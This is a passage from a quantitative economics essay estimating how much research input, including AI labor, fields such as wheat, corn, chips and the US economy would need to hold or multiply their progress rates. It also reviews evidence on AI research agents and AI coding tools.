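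Staff numbers are also an incomplete measure of research input in AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that if companies choose their inputs to minimize costs, the growth rate of research input is the average of the growth rates of staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers, weighted by spending on each. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Suppose the other two thirds went to computing for experiments, which grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, by 3.3 times a year. M after a decade would then be about 29,000 if staff doubled each year and 110,000 if it tripled. Counting computing raises the requirement because the stock of chips has grown faster than staff.

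I would not use any of these figures as a ten-year forecast, because they extrapolate from a trend of two or three years. Cunningham and colleagues also don't expect steady progress to last if AI begins to speed up its own development. Over two years, the same staff growth gives an M of 4 to 9, which is more plausible.

### Equal percentages or equal steps

All the figures so far measure progress as percentage growth. In a short post for Equitable Growth the month the working paper came out, DeLong (2017) accepted that research is getting harder "in the level-log specification they adopt" but asked why that should be the benchmark. A level-log specification uses the number of researchers itself and the logarithm of the technology level, so research productivity counts as constant only if a constant number of researchers produces a constant percentage gain.

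*Draft for comment*, an essay for the website The Roots of Progress, uses an analogy to show why this can seem unreasonable. A company has 5 salespeople who each sell $1 million a year. The next year it has 10, who also sell $1 million each, so total sales double. If the company defined sales productivity as percentage growth divided by the number of salespeople, it would conclude that productivity halved each time it doubled its team, even though each person sells as much as before.

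The same choice decides the result for chips, as the first section showed. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, estimates that transistors added per researcher rose 64,197-fold. Its transistor count grew slightly more slowly than the one in the first section's estimate.

The equation can handle a target of equal yearly steps too. The absolute yearly gain is g × A, which equals θ × I^λ × A^(1−β). Setting its growth rate to zero gives

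growth rate of I = (β − 1) × g ÷ λ

At a β of 1, this is zero, and a constant research workforce produces equal steps forever. Below 1, the workforce can shrink. With equal steps, A rises in a straight line and g falls, so the required growth changes over time and M is no longer e^(h × T). It is

M = (1 + g × T)^((β − 1)/λ)

where g is today's progress rate. The table uses a λ of 1.

| Reference case | Input growth needed today for equal steps | M after 10 years | M after 30 years |
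|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, version 2 | 2.4% | 1.26 | 1.9 |
| US economy | 3.7% | 1.42 | 2.5 |
| Moore's law | −28% | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Corn, version 1 | 8.5% | 2.22 | 8.5 |

When λ is 1, changing the target lowers the required growth today by exactly g, which is about one percentage point for slow-progressing crops and 35 points for chips. DeLong's objection therefore reverses the result for chips but leaves most of it intact for wheat, corn and the economy. It also restores the spread between fields that the percentage target had removed, since corn now needs more than 7 times the input multiple of chips after a decade, instead of 1.4 times.

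The percentage target has two practical advantages over the target of equal steps. First, it needs only the ratio β/λ, which the published estimates measure, while the target of equal steps also needs λ by itself. If λ is 0.75, the required growth falls by 1.33 × g instead of g. Second, the percentage target doesn't depend on the unit. Under the target of equal steps, counting transistors along the edge of a chip instead of on its whole surface changes the required growth for chips from −28% a year to about −10%, because equal steps along the edge are increasingly large steps in the total.

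### The corn case

Corn research seems to be a clear case of research that has not become harder in absolute terms. In *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, an essay for the OECD, Matt Clancy of the Institute for Progress points out that US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008 while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre each year. Because yields rose from roughly 100 bushels to 150, the same yearly gain went from 1.5% growth to 1.0%. Clancy uses the case to explain the disagreement over whether ideas are getting harder to find, and warns that the actual calculations are less simple.

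If constant research produced equal steps of progress, β would be 1, but Bloom and colleagues' two estimates for corn are 7.2 and 4.5. As the next table shows, the definition of progress explains only a small part of this gap.

| Research counted | Input growth to hold percentage growth | Input growth to hold yearly bushels gained |
|---|---|---|
| All US agricultural research, 1980–2008 | about 1.4% | 0 |
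| Corn seed and crop protection, 1969–2009 (version 2) | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| Corn seed only, 1969–2009 (version 1) | 9.9% | 8.5% |

The estimates for corn differ mostly because they count different research. The requirement rises by 8.5 points from the top row to the bottom, but falls by only 1.4 points from the left column to the right. Between 1969 and 2009, research on corn seed grew 23-fold, while research on seed and crop protection together grew 5-fold. Even when measured in bushels, gains per effective researcher fell about 30-fold on version 1 and 7-fold on version 2.

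Total agricultural research can stay flat while corn research grows, because the total covers every crop and animal and their shares of it have changed. According to *Agricultural Research and Productivity*, from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service (ERS), private spending on agricultural and food research nearly doubled after inflation between 2003 and 2013 while public spending fell, so an economist who followed only public budgets would conclude that research was shrinking.

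Bloom and colleagues had to divide private research spending among crops using shares from several separate studies, and errors in those shares could make corn research appear to grow faster than it did. For someone planning corn research, version 2 still seems the best of the three, and it gives an M of 1.9 after ten years instead of 2.7.

Clancy's *Is technological progress in US agriculture slowing?* cites evidence that agricultural research has its largest effect on productivity about 20 years later. If so, much of the yield growth between 1980 and 2008 came from research done between 1960 and 1988. Agricultural research was still growing in the 1970s, so the equal steps may partly reflect that growth, and constant research might not have sustained them.

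This delay does not change h in steady growth, but it changes when the research has to happen. AI labor added to corn breeding today would have its largest effect in the 2040s, and past research has already largely determined how fast yields grow over the next decade. AI might shorten the delay, but part of it is the time farmers take to adopt new methods and reorganize their farms, which more researchers would do little to speed up.

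All three rows exclude research outside agriculture. Clancy reports that, in most cases, the majority of ideas behind patented farm technologies came from outside agricultural research. If those outside fields slow down, corn breeders may need more input growth than any of the three series suggests.

### The case for percentages

Bloom and colleagues were testing the assumption about percentage growth behind Romer's model. According to *Draft for comment*, Romer chose it partly for mathematical convenience and wrote that unbounded growth was more like an assumption of his model than a result. Later economists kept the assumption, so a test of it had to use the same definition. Bloom and colleagues add that patent counts for most of the twentieth century are consistent with it, and they kept the definition in the 2020 version.

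Bloom and colleagues also have a better argument, which is that they count effective researchers, so keeping research input constant still means raising spending in line with wages. In Clancy's example, a scientist's inflation-adjusted salary rises from $20,000 in 1950 to $80,000 in 2000. An industry that employs 1,000 effective researchers throughout has to raise its spending from $20 million to $80 million. Bloom and colleagues ask whether this fourfold increase in spending keeps percentage growth constant, which is a less demanding test than asking whether a fixed budget would.

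For the economy as a whole, the two definitions of progress then give nearly the same result. If every real dollar of research adds the same absolute amount to A, and wages and research spending both rise in proportion to A, then a constant number of effective researchers spends more each year and produces constant percentage growth. The 41-fold fall in US research productivity since the 1930s is therefore also, roughly, a fall in the absolute gain per real dollar. This argument does not apply to the chip result, because transistor counts grew far faster than wages.

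Guzey and colleagues' second objection is harder to answer. Bloom and colleagues use absolute gains for life expectancy because it has risen in a straight line, but percentages for crop yields, which also rose in roughly a straight line. Guzey and colleagues argue that choosing the definition to fit the historical trend makes output look constant by construction, so research productivity has to fall whenever research grows. They calculate that medical research productivity fell 1.9-fold using percentage growth in life expectancy, but rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006 if each further year of life takes exponentially more ideas. The objection is a fair criticism of comparing medicine with chips, but it matters less for holding a single field's progress rate, because the planner can choose the target openly.

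That choice should depend on what people use the technology for. If demand for grain grows by a constant percentage each year and farmland does not expand, yields have to grow by the same percentage. If demand levels off, adding the same number of bushels per acre each year may be more than enough.

For AI software, with r and λ both at 1, β is 1, so equal steps in algorithmic efficiency need no growth in research input, while equal percentage gains need a 59,000-fold increase over a decade. But equal steps would feel like a severe slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI benchmarks, rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. On that basis, tripling efficiency every year adds about 7 index points a year. Equal steps from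 the same starting pace would add about 5 points in the first year and only about half a point in the tenth.

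## Doubling a field's progress rate, and larger accelerations

As the first section explained, doubling a field's progress rate takes an immediate increase in research input and faster growth afterwards. Both requirements follow from the ratio form of the equation. If the target is k times today's progress rate, the equation becomes

k = M^λ × (A later ÷ A today)^(−β)

After T years at a progress rate of k × g, the technology level has risen by a factor of e^(k × g × T). Putting this in and solving for M gives

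M = k^(1/λ) × e^((β/λ) × k × g × T) = k^(1/λ) × e^(k × h × T)

On the first day the exponential equals 1, so the field's research input has to jump immediately to k^(1/λ) times today's level. After that, it has to grow at a rate of k × h per year.

The invented field from the first section has 1,000 researchers, a λ of 0.75 and an h of 8%. To double its progress rate, it must immediately grow to about 2,500 researchers and then add 16% a year, reaching about 12,500 after ten years. To keep its original rate, it would need only 2,200 researchers by the end of the same decade.

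The size of the jump depends only on k and λ.

| Target | Jump at λ = 1 | Jump at λ = 0.75 | Jump at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's rate | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 5 times | 5 | 8.5 | 25 |
| 10 times | 10 | 21.5 | 100 |

For a short burst of progress, nearly all of the required increase in research input comes from the initial jump. With λ at 1, doubling the rate for a single year requires an M of 2.1 in wheat and 2.4 in corn. After the jump, research input takes 10.5 years to double again in wheat and 3.5 years in corn.

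### Ten years of faster progress

The next table gives the input multiple in the tenth year for the four reference cases, with λ at 1.

| Reference case | h | Hold the rate | Double it | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, version 2 | 3.3% | 1.4 | 3.9 | 26 | 270 |
| US economy | 5.3% | 1.7 | 5.8 | 71 | 2,000 |
| Moore's law | 6.8% | 2.0 | 7.8 | 150 | 9,000 |
| Corn, version 1 | 9.9% | 2.7 | 14.5 | 710 | 199,000 |
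| Corn's multiple ÷ wheat's | | 1.9 | 3.7 | 27 | 735 |

Dividing corn's multiple by wheat's cancels the jump, which is the same in every row, and leaves e^((difference in h) × k × T). Corn and wheat differ by 6.6 percentage points of h. Over a decade at an unchanged rate, k × T is 10, and the two crops' multiples differ by less than a factor of two. At ten times that rate over the same decade, k × T is 100, and the multiples differ by almost three orders of magnitude.

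k × T is the number of years of normal progress that a target packs in. Corn's multiple reaches ten times wheat's once a target covers about 35 years of normal progress. It makes no difference whether the fields cover those years at today's rate, in about 17 years at double the rate, or in three and a half years at ten times the rate. Below that point, a planner can get away with a rough estimate of h. Well above it, the estimate of h decides the answer.

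The choice of which research to count then matters a great deal too. In version 2, which adds crop protection to seed research, corn has an h of 6.2%, and a tenfold progress rate requires a multiple of about 4,900. That is 18 times the wheat figure for the same version, so most of the 735-fold gap comes from comparing a narrow measure of corn research with a broad measure of wheat research.

Faster progress also raises the research input a field needs afterward. After ten years at ten times the normal rate, a field faces the problems it would otherwise have reached in a century. It could then return to its old progress rate with a tenth of its researchers, but that would still be 27 times today's input for wheat and about 20,000 times for corn, and the input would have to keep growing at h.

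Accelerating software for AI requires very large multiples of today's research staff within a year or two, because its h is already high. If holding the recent pace requires tripling research staff every year, doubling that pace for two years requires 2 × 3^4, or 162, times today's staff. Increasing the pace tenfold for one year requires 10 × 3^10, or about 590,000, times today's staff.

No amount of research could deliver the tenfold acceleration shown for chips. A decade at that rate would match a century of doubling every two years, which multiplies the number of transistors by about 10^15. A processor that began with 10 billion transistors would end the decade with more than 10^25, about 500 times the number of atoms in a gram of silicon. The equation includes no physical limit, so the 9,000 figure is what continuing the historical pattern would require, if it could continue. Corn is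 less extreme, since a century at its average rate would bring yields to about four times today's.

### Whether progress or the calendar makes research harder

The large multiples depend on the equation's assumption that research gets harder because the field advances. If a field advances ten times as fast, its research productivity also falls ten times as fast. If research instead got harder only as time passed, speeding up progress would not make productivity fall any faster.

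Bloom and colleagues mention two explanations of that second kind. Established companies may have shifted their research toward protecting their market position, and a decline in public spending on basic research may have left everyone else with less to build on. If causes like these explained the whole decline, research input would have to jump by a factor of k^(1/λ) and then grow at h instead of k × h. Progress at ten times the usual rate for ten years would then require multiplying research input by 14 in wheat, 17 in the US economy, 20 in chips and 27 in corn, so the fields would no longer differ by orders of magnitude.

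Historical data can hardly show whether research gets harder because of progress or because time passes. Where progress was steady, the technology level rose along with time, and the chip series assumes the two rose in perfect step. It seems likely that most of the difficulty comes from progress, since breeders and engineers make the easier improvements first. But it is plausible that time also contributes, which would change the result a lot. If half of corn's 9.9% came from the passage of time, the requirement for a tenfold acceleration would drop from 199,000 to about 2,300.

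### A growing workforce and a constant one

Some purposes don't require a tenfold rate in every year. The "century in a decade" that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts concerns only the level technology reaches after ten years. A field could reach that level with a workforce that is large from the start and never grows, though its progress would be very fast at first and slow down later.

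To find the size of that workforce, it helps to follow A^β instead of A. Erdil and colleagues show that the equation can be rearranged so that A^β rises each year by β × θ × I^λ, an amount that no longer depends on A. With constant research input, A^β therefore rises in a straight line. If A is 1 today, then after T years

A^β = 1 + β × g × M^λ × T

where g is today's progress rate. The target is k × T years of normal progress, so A has to reach e^(k × g × T). When λ is 1, β × g equals h, and solving for M gives

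M = (e^(k × h × T) − 1) ÷ (h × T)

For a century of normal progress in ten years, this is (e^(100h) − 1) ÷ (10h).

| Reference case | Growing workforce, M in year ten | Constant workforce, M throughout | Time to the first 50 years' worth of progress, constant workforce | Progress rate in year ten, constant workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, version 2 | 270 | 79 | 19 months | 2.9 times today's |
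| US economy | 2,000 | 376 | 8 months | 1.9 times |
| Moore's law | 9,000 | 1,320 | 4 months | 1.5 times |
| Corn, version 1 | 199,000 | 20,100 | 26 days | 1.0 times |

The constant workforce has a much lower peak than the growing one, but when λ is 1 it saves no work, because the technology level in year ten depends only on total researcher-years. Both workforces average 79 times today's input in wheat and 20,100 times in corn.

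When λ is below 1, the constant workforce needs less total work than a growing one, because the growing workforce loses more to duplication at its peak. With λ at 0.75 and h unchanged, corn needs a constant 29,600 times today's input, or an average of 43,400 times if the workforce grows. For wheat, the figures are 155 and 170.

The constant workforce is unrealistic for crops at this speed. A corn plant takes months to grow, so no number of breeders could complete fifty years' worth of yield improvements in 26 days. Researcher-years spent waiting for plants would have to be made up later. For crops, a workforce that grows as the field can absorb it seems closer to what would happen, although its peak is higher. The constant workforce is a better guide in a field where most of the work is thinking or simulation.

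Suppose a field already expands its research fast enough to hold its progress rate, and from today on it has twice the research input it would otherwise have had in every year. Its progress rate doubles at first, then gradually returns to its previous level. The field eventually stays 0.69 ÷ h years ahead of its old schedule, which is 21 years for wheat, 13 for the US economy, 10 for chips and 7 for corn. These leads equal the half-lives of research productivity and don't depend on λ.

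A tenfold increase instead of a doubling would put the four fields 70, 43, 34 and 23 years ahead. The lead builds up gradually, and the fields again differ only modestly over a short period. If λ is 1 and the input doubles, wheat would be 7.5 years ahead after the first decade and corn nearly 5.

### Doubling the technology level

The figures for doubling a field's progress rate are easy to confuse with those for doubling its technology level, A. The latter are the multiples of today's research input that a field needs to keep progressing at today's rate once A has doubled, given by 2^(β/λ). With λ = 1 and the published values of β, the multiple is 1.15 for chips, 11 for the US economy, 13 for wheat and 147 for corn.

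Reading these figures as the research needed to double the rate of progress would wrongly suggest that chips could speed up with almost no extra research and that corn would need ten times more research than it does. The figures also refer to different dates, because at past average rates chips double their technology level every two years, the US economy in about 44, corn in 50 and wheat in 78.

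Like β, the multiple for the technology level depends on the unit. Counting transistors along the edge of a chip raises this multiple from 1.15 to 1.32 but doesn't change the multiple for the progress rate.

β matters most for doubling the level without any growth in research input. With λ at 1, this takes (2^β − 1) ÷ h years, which is a little over 2 years for chips and nearly 1,500 for corn. On version 2, corn takes about 350 years. The corn figures are probably best read as a sign that progress would nearly stop with a constant research workforce, because a β estimated over forty years is weak evidence about the next thousand.

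### What is known about λ

The jump makes λ matter much more than it did for holding the rate constant. λ is also likely to be lowest for the jump, because the jump is sudden.

Bloom and colleagues have several reasons for using a λ of 1 in their main results. Their measure of research input already gives less weight to weaker candidates, so λ only has to cover duplication and similar losses. They also cite Kremer, who considered whether λ might be above 1 because of network effects, and Zeira, who showed that patent races and duplication can occur even when λ is 1.

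Expanding an AI workforce does not require hiring weaker candidates, since the ten-thousandth copy of a program is as able as the first. Duplicated work might be a larger problem than it is with human researchers, because copies of the same program have the same training and may tend to try the same ideas first. But a company that runs thousands of copies can assign each a different task, which thousands of competing laboratories cannot do.

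Direct estimates of λ are rare and imprecise. For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues estimate a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. Doubling the progress rate requires 1.7 times today's research input if λ is 1.33, and 3.9 times if it is one standard error lower, at 0.51. They could not rule out a λ of zero, at which no amount of research input would speed up progress.

λ is hard to estimate because research input and productivity rose almost in parallel after 1948, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of data therefore contain about as much information on λ as three independent observations. They conclude that any belief that more researchers drove US productivity growth has to rest on reasons outside these data.

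Erdil and colleagues' best estimate is for the chess engine Stockfish, where λ is 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08. At that value, doubling the rate of progress immediately takes about 6 times as much testing, and a tenfold rate takes about 360 times as much. But the input here is the number of tests run each day, and developers may well think up good ideas faster or slower than they can test them. They also point out that people may put more effort into a field when it looks promising, which could make the estimate too high or too low. In computer vision, their interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02, so doubling the rate could immediately take anywhere from 1.1 to 11 times as much research input.

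Pooling many studies has not settled the figure either. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier estimates, that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research input. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, did a meta-analysis of this effect because individual results differ so much that its size is hard to assess. The evidence seems to favor a λ below 1 but doesn't establish how far below.

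### Whether AI-assisted research crowds together

No one seems to have estimated λ for AI labor, but there is some evidence on how scientists who use AI choose their topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million research papers. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't and receive nearly five times as many citations. But it also reports that AI use shrinks the range of topics scientists study by 4.63% and reduces their engagement with one another's work by 22%.

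*AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, looked at how this happens. It measured engagement by how often papers that cite the same original paper also cite each other. Papers that build on AI-assisted work cited each other less often. Some of the papers that didn't cite each other were also extremely close in content, which suggests that their authors were unknowingly doing overlapping research. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds". They think AI draws scientists toward established problems with plenty of data.

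Overlapping research lowers λ in the equation, so these findings are a reason, though a fairly weak one, to expect a lower λ for AI labor. The study covers human scientists who used AI tools, going back to 1980, and most of those tools had little in common with an AI system that does research by itself. The scientists who adopted them may also have already differed from their colleagues. And a contraction of less than 5% in the range of topics is small next to a threefold difference in the number of papers, although neither figure measures scientific progress.

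In one case, however, AI seems to have spread researchers out. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews research on the risk that scientists with similar AI tools converge on the same ideas, but it also describes a study by Hill and Stein of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After AlphaFold2's release, basic research increased on proteins whose structure had previously been unknown, compared with proteins whose structure was already available.

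The effect may depend on how capable the AI is. Bazzichi and colleagues cite models by Gans in which moderately capable AI makes familiar topics easier to work on, so scientists stay with them, while highly capable AI leads scientists to more novel questions. Their own model of competing firms gives almost the opposite pattern under certain conditions. When AI does a small share of research tasks, automating more of them encourages firms to combine ideas from distant fields. Beyond some point, rivals innovate so quickly that a bold invention is no longer worth the risk, and firms go back to smaller advances. These are theoretical results about which projects people choose, so we cannot derive a value of λ from them.

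### When λ falls below its historical value

If λ is lower for AI labor than it was for people, both the jump and h change. The second section warned against dividing a published β by λ because β already includes past crowding, but that covers only the crowding of human researchers. If λ was 1 historically and drops to 0.75 as AI labor takes over, β stays the same and h has to rise by a third. For corn, h goes from 9.9% to 13.2%.

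The table compares this case with one where λ was 0.75 all along. All figures are for the tenth year, and the lower λ applies to everything the field adds from today.

| Reference case | Double the rate, λ always 1 | Double, λ always 0.75 | Double, λ falls from 1 to 0.75 | 10 times, λ always 1 | 10 times, λ always 0.75 | 10 times, λ falls from 1 to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, version 2 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 270 | 580 | 1,750 |
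| US economy | 5.8 | 7.3 | 10.4 | 2,000 | 4,300 | 25,000 |
| Moore's law | 7.8 | 9.8 | 15 | 9,000 | 19,000 | 187,000 |
| Corn, version 1 | 14.5 | 18 | 35 | 199,000 | 429,000 | 11.6 million |

If λ was always 0.75, every requirement is multiplied by the same amount, about 1.3 for a doubled rate and 2.2 for a tenfold one. If λ falls to 0.75, M is raised to the power of 4/3, which increases the requirement most in the fields that already need the most labor. The increase is manageable in all four cases for a doubled rate, but for a tenfold rate in corn, this fairly small change in λ raises the requirement almost 60-fold.

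### If progress depends on the logarithm of research input

A λ below 1 still means that each doubling of research input raises the progress rate by the same percentage. Returns could diminish faster than that. One simple alternative makes the progress rate proportional to the logarithm of research input:

g = θ × ln(I)

Here each doubling of input adds the same number of percentage points to the progress rate. Doubling the rate requires doubling ln(I), which means squaring I. A field with 1,000 researchers would need a million, and a field with 10,000 would need 100 million.

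Taken literally, this formula gives an answer that depends on the unit used for research input, I. If a field has 1,000 researchers and they are counted in thousands, I is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Using the formula therefore requires specifying how much research input produces no progress at all and measuring I as a multiple of that amount.

A comparison with the standard equation is fairer if that amount is set so that both forms respond equally to a small change in research input today. If a 1% increase in research input raises the progress rate by λ percent today, multiplying the rate by k then requires multiplying research input by e^((k − 1)/λ).

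| Target | λ today | Jump in the standard equation | Jump in the logarithmic form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's rate | 1 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 2 times | 0.75 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 2 times | 0.5 | 4 | 7.4 |
| 10 times | 1 | 10 | 8,100 |
| 10 times | 0.75 | 21.5 | 163,000 |
| 10 times | 0.5 | 100 | 66 million |

The choice of formula raises the jump needed to double the rate by less than a factor of two, but it matters more than anything else in this section except h when the goal is a tenfold rate. These comparisons exclude any growth needed to offset research getting harder.

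The logarithmic form also omits A, so research never gets harder, as in Romer's model. This conflicts with the record of chips. Multiplying by A^(−β), as in the standard equation, would remove the conflict, but the two forms would then be hard to tell apart in historical data, because a larger β can offset a stronger effect of research input. Over the periods that Bloom and colleagues studied, research input grew about 2-fold in wheat, 18-fold in chips and 23-fold in both corn and the US economy. None of these fields has ever had a sudden 10-fold increase, let alone an 8,000-fold one.

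## Converting input multiples into AI researcher-equivalents

A planner can turn an input multiple into a number of AI researchers in three steps. The first is to find the field's effective researchers today. Multiplying them by M gives the research input that the target requires at the chosen date. The planner then subtracts the human researchers the field expects to have by then, and AI labor has to supply the rest:

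AI researcher-equivalents = (effective researchers today × M) − human researchers at that date

The table applies the formula to a field with 10,000 effective researchers today and λ = 1. All figures are for the tenth year. Human research input stays at 10,000 except in the third column, where it keeps growing at the field's past rate.

| Reference case | Hold the rate | Hold it, human research growing as before | Double the rate | 10 times the rate |
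|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, version 2 | 3,900 | 2,100 | 29,000 | 2.7 million |
| US economy | 7,000 | 1,600 | 48,000 | 20 million |
| Moore's law | 9,700 | 0 | 68,000 | 90 million |
| Corn, version 1 | 16,900 | 5,100 | 135,000 | 2 billion |

The forecast of human research matters a lot when the target is only to hold the rate constant. If chip companies keep expanding their research as they did from 1971 to 2014, they need no AI labor to meet that target. If half of the wheat researchers left, the requirement in wheat would rise from 3,900 to 8,900 AI researcher-equivalents. When the target is to double the rate, growth in human research at its past pace reduces the requirement by at most about 14%, and for a tenfold rate it makes almost no difference.

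A field that only maintains its rate can add AI labor gradually, starting from zero, but doubling the rate requires 10,000 researcher-equivalents on the first day in all four cases, and a tenfold rate requires 90,000.

### How the size of a field changes the ranking

Fields differ in size, so the field with the highest multiple may not need the most AI labor. Bloom and colleagues publish research input for chips, crops and the economy as an index that starts at 1, which is enough to estimate h but doesn't give a headcount. A planner has to estimate the headcount by dividing the field's research spending by a skilled wage.

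US universities are one case where this is roughly possible. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) reports that they have spent over $2 billion a year on research equipment and software since 2010, about 4% of their direct research spending. Total direct spending is therefore around $50 billion a year, which is equivalent to 500,000 effective researchers at a wage of $100,000. The next table assigns universities the h of the US economy and compares them with corn research at two assumed sizes.

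| Field | Effective researchers today | Hold the rate | Double it | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US universities | 500,000 | 350,000 | 2.4 million | 1 billion |
| Corn, if large | 10,000 | 16,900 | 135,000 | 2 billion |
| Corn, if small | 1,000 | 1,700 | 13,500 | 200 million |

To keep the rate of progress constant, universities need about 20 times as much AI labor as corn research at its larger assumed size, although their input multiple is lower. To raise the rate tenfold, corn research needs more AI labor than universities, unless its assumed size is small. US research as a whole is a larger field than either, since universities do only part of it.

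By a similar comparison, wheat needs more AI labor than corn if it has more than 4.3 times as many effective researchers and both fields hold their rates. The threshold rises to 4.7 times if both fields double their rates, and to 738 times if both increase them tenfold. Field size can therefore easily determine which field needs more AI labor for modest targets, but h usually determines it for extreme ones.

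The headcount must also cover the same research as the estimate of h. For corn, the 9.9% estimate applies to spending on seed research alone, and the 6.2% estimate applies to spending on seed and crop protection research together. If the second budget is about twice the first, both pairings give nearly the same requirement for holding the rate. Using the larger budget with the higher h would double that requirement.

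### Why an AI agent is not a researcher-equivalent

Converting researcher-equivalents into a number of running AI agents requires several more estimates. Suppose an agent runs all 8,760 hours of the year and a person works 2,000, so the agent works 4.4 times as many hours. If it also works five times as fast, it does as much work as 22 people.

Most of that work may be useless. If a tenth of it is as good as what an average researcher would have produced, the agent is worth 2.2 researchers. If checking its output takes a fifth of one person's time, its net contribution is 2.0 researchers. But if only a hundredth of the work is usable and checking takes just as long, the net contribution falls to 0.02.

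Supervision also limits how many agents a field can use. If supervising each agent takes a fifth of a person's time, 10,000 researchers can supervise 50,000 agents but have no time left for their own research. If a tenth of the agents' output is usable, they add about 100,000 researcher-equivalents after subtracting the lost human work. That would be enough to double the rate of progress for a decade in wheat, chips or the US economy, but not in corn.

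When λ is below 1, one agent working ten times as fast is probably worth more than ten agents at normal speed, because the faster agent can learn from each result before starting the next experiment and is less likely to repeat its own work.

The share of tasks AI can do sets a stricter limit. If every project needs the same mix of tasks and AI takes over 80% of the work, people must still do the other 20%, so each person can handle at most five times as many projects, however fast or cheap the AI is. Reaching a multiple of M with the same human workforce therefore requires AI to take over at least 1 − 1/M of the work people now do.

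| Reference case | Hold the rate for 10 years | Double it | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, version 2 | 28% | 74% | 99.6% |
| US economy | 41% | 83% | 99.95% |
| Moore's law | 49% | 87% | 99.99% |
| Corn, version 1 | 63% | 93% | 99.9995% |

AI that assists people seems able to do the share of research work each field needs to maintain its current rate of progress. Sustaining ten times that rate for ten years would require nearly complete automation in every field. In corn research, people could spend only about one hour on work that now takes them 200,000 hours.

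### Evidence from AI agents doing research

AI agents can already do much of the work in an AI research project but cannot complete one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data has changed. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

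The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main failures were in judgment. The agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and settled on negative results that the evidence didn't support. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

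More of the same labor would probably not have helped, because both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. In the earlier calculation, this corresponds to a usable share of zero for whole projects, so even a million agents would equal zero researcher-equivalents. Running many agents and keeping the best papers might work if an AI reviewer could identify good ones. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, but both final papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether it could distinguish good papers from bad ones or would have rejected any paper.

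Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. A second test on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had similar results. The finding applies to mid-2026 systems and may not last long. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

They also point out that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended questions. Agents have beaten human experts at several tasks with a fixed numerical goal, such as speeding up the training of small language models. A field where most work can be scored quickly and reliably could therefore get many more researcher-equivalents from each agent. Crop yield is easy to score, but each test takes a season.

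### From more code to more software

In a much larger study of software development, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week of the previous year. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that finish a task alone.

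The next table shows output after adopting the tools as a multiple of output without them. The last column shows how many developers a workforce of 10,000 would seem to have gained.

| What is counted | Output multiple | Apparent gain for 10,000 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 163,000 |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 29,000 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 | 18,000 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 | 15,000 |
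| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 5,000 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 3,000 |

If AI raised research input by as much as it raised commits, a field of 10,000 researchers would gain 18,000 researcher-equivalents, enough to maintain even corn's rate of progress for a decade. The field would gain only 3,000 if research input rose by as much as releases, which is too few even for wheat. A planner who measures AI labor by activity, such as commits, could therefore overstate its contribution sixfold.

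Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop between stages to the need for people to review, test and launch the software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human review.

Release counts may overstate the benefit too. The number of new apps rose moderately across four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be of low quality, or users may need more time to find them, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

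However, the figure for releases excludes the most autonomous agents because they cannot release software directly, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* The gap could narrow as AI takes over more of the review. Demirer and colleagues also caution that their figures may not apply to other kinds of work, because generative AI is most advanced in software.

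Cunningham and colleagues list direct measures of how much models contribute to AI research itself, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces, among the biggest unknowns that AI companies could help resolve by publishing data.

### When equipment and experiments stay fixed

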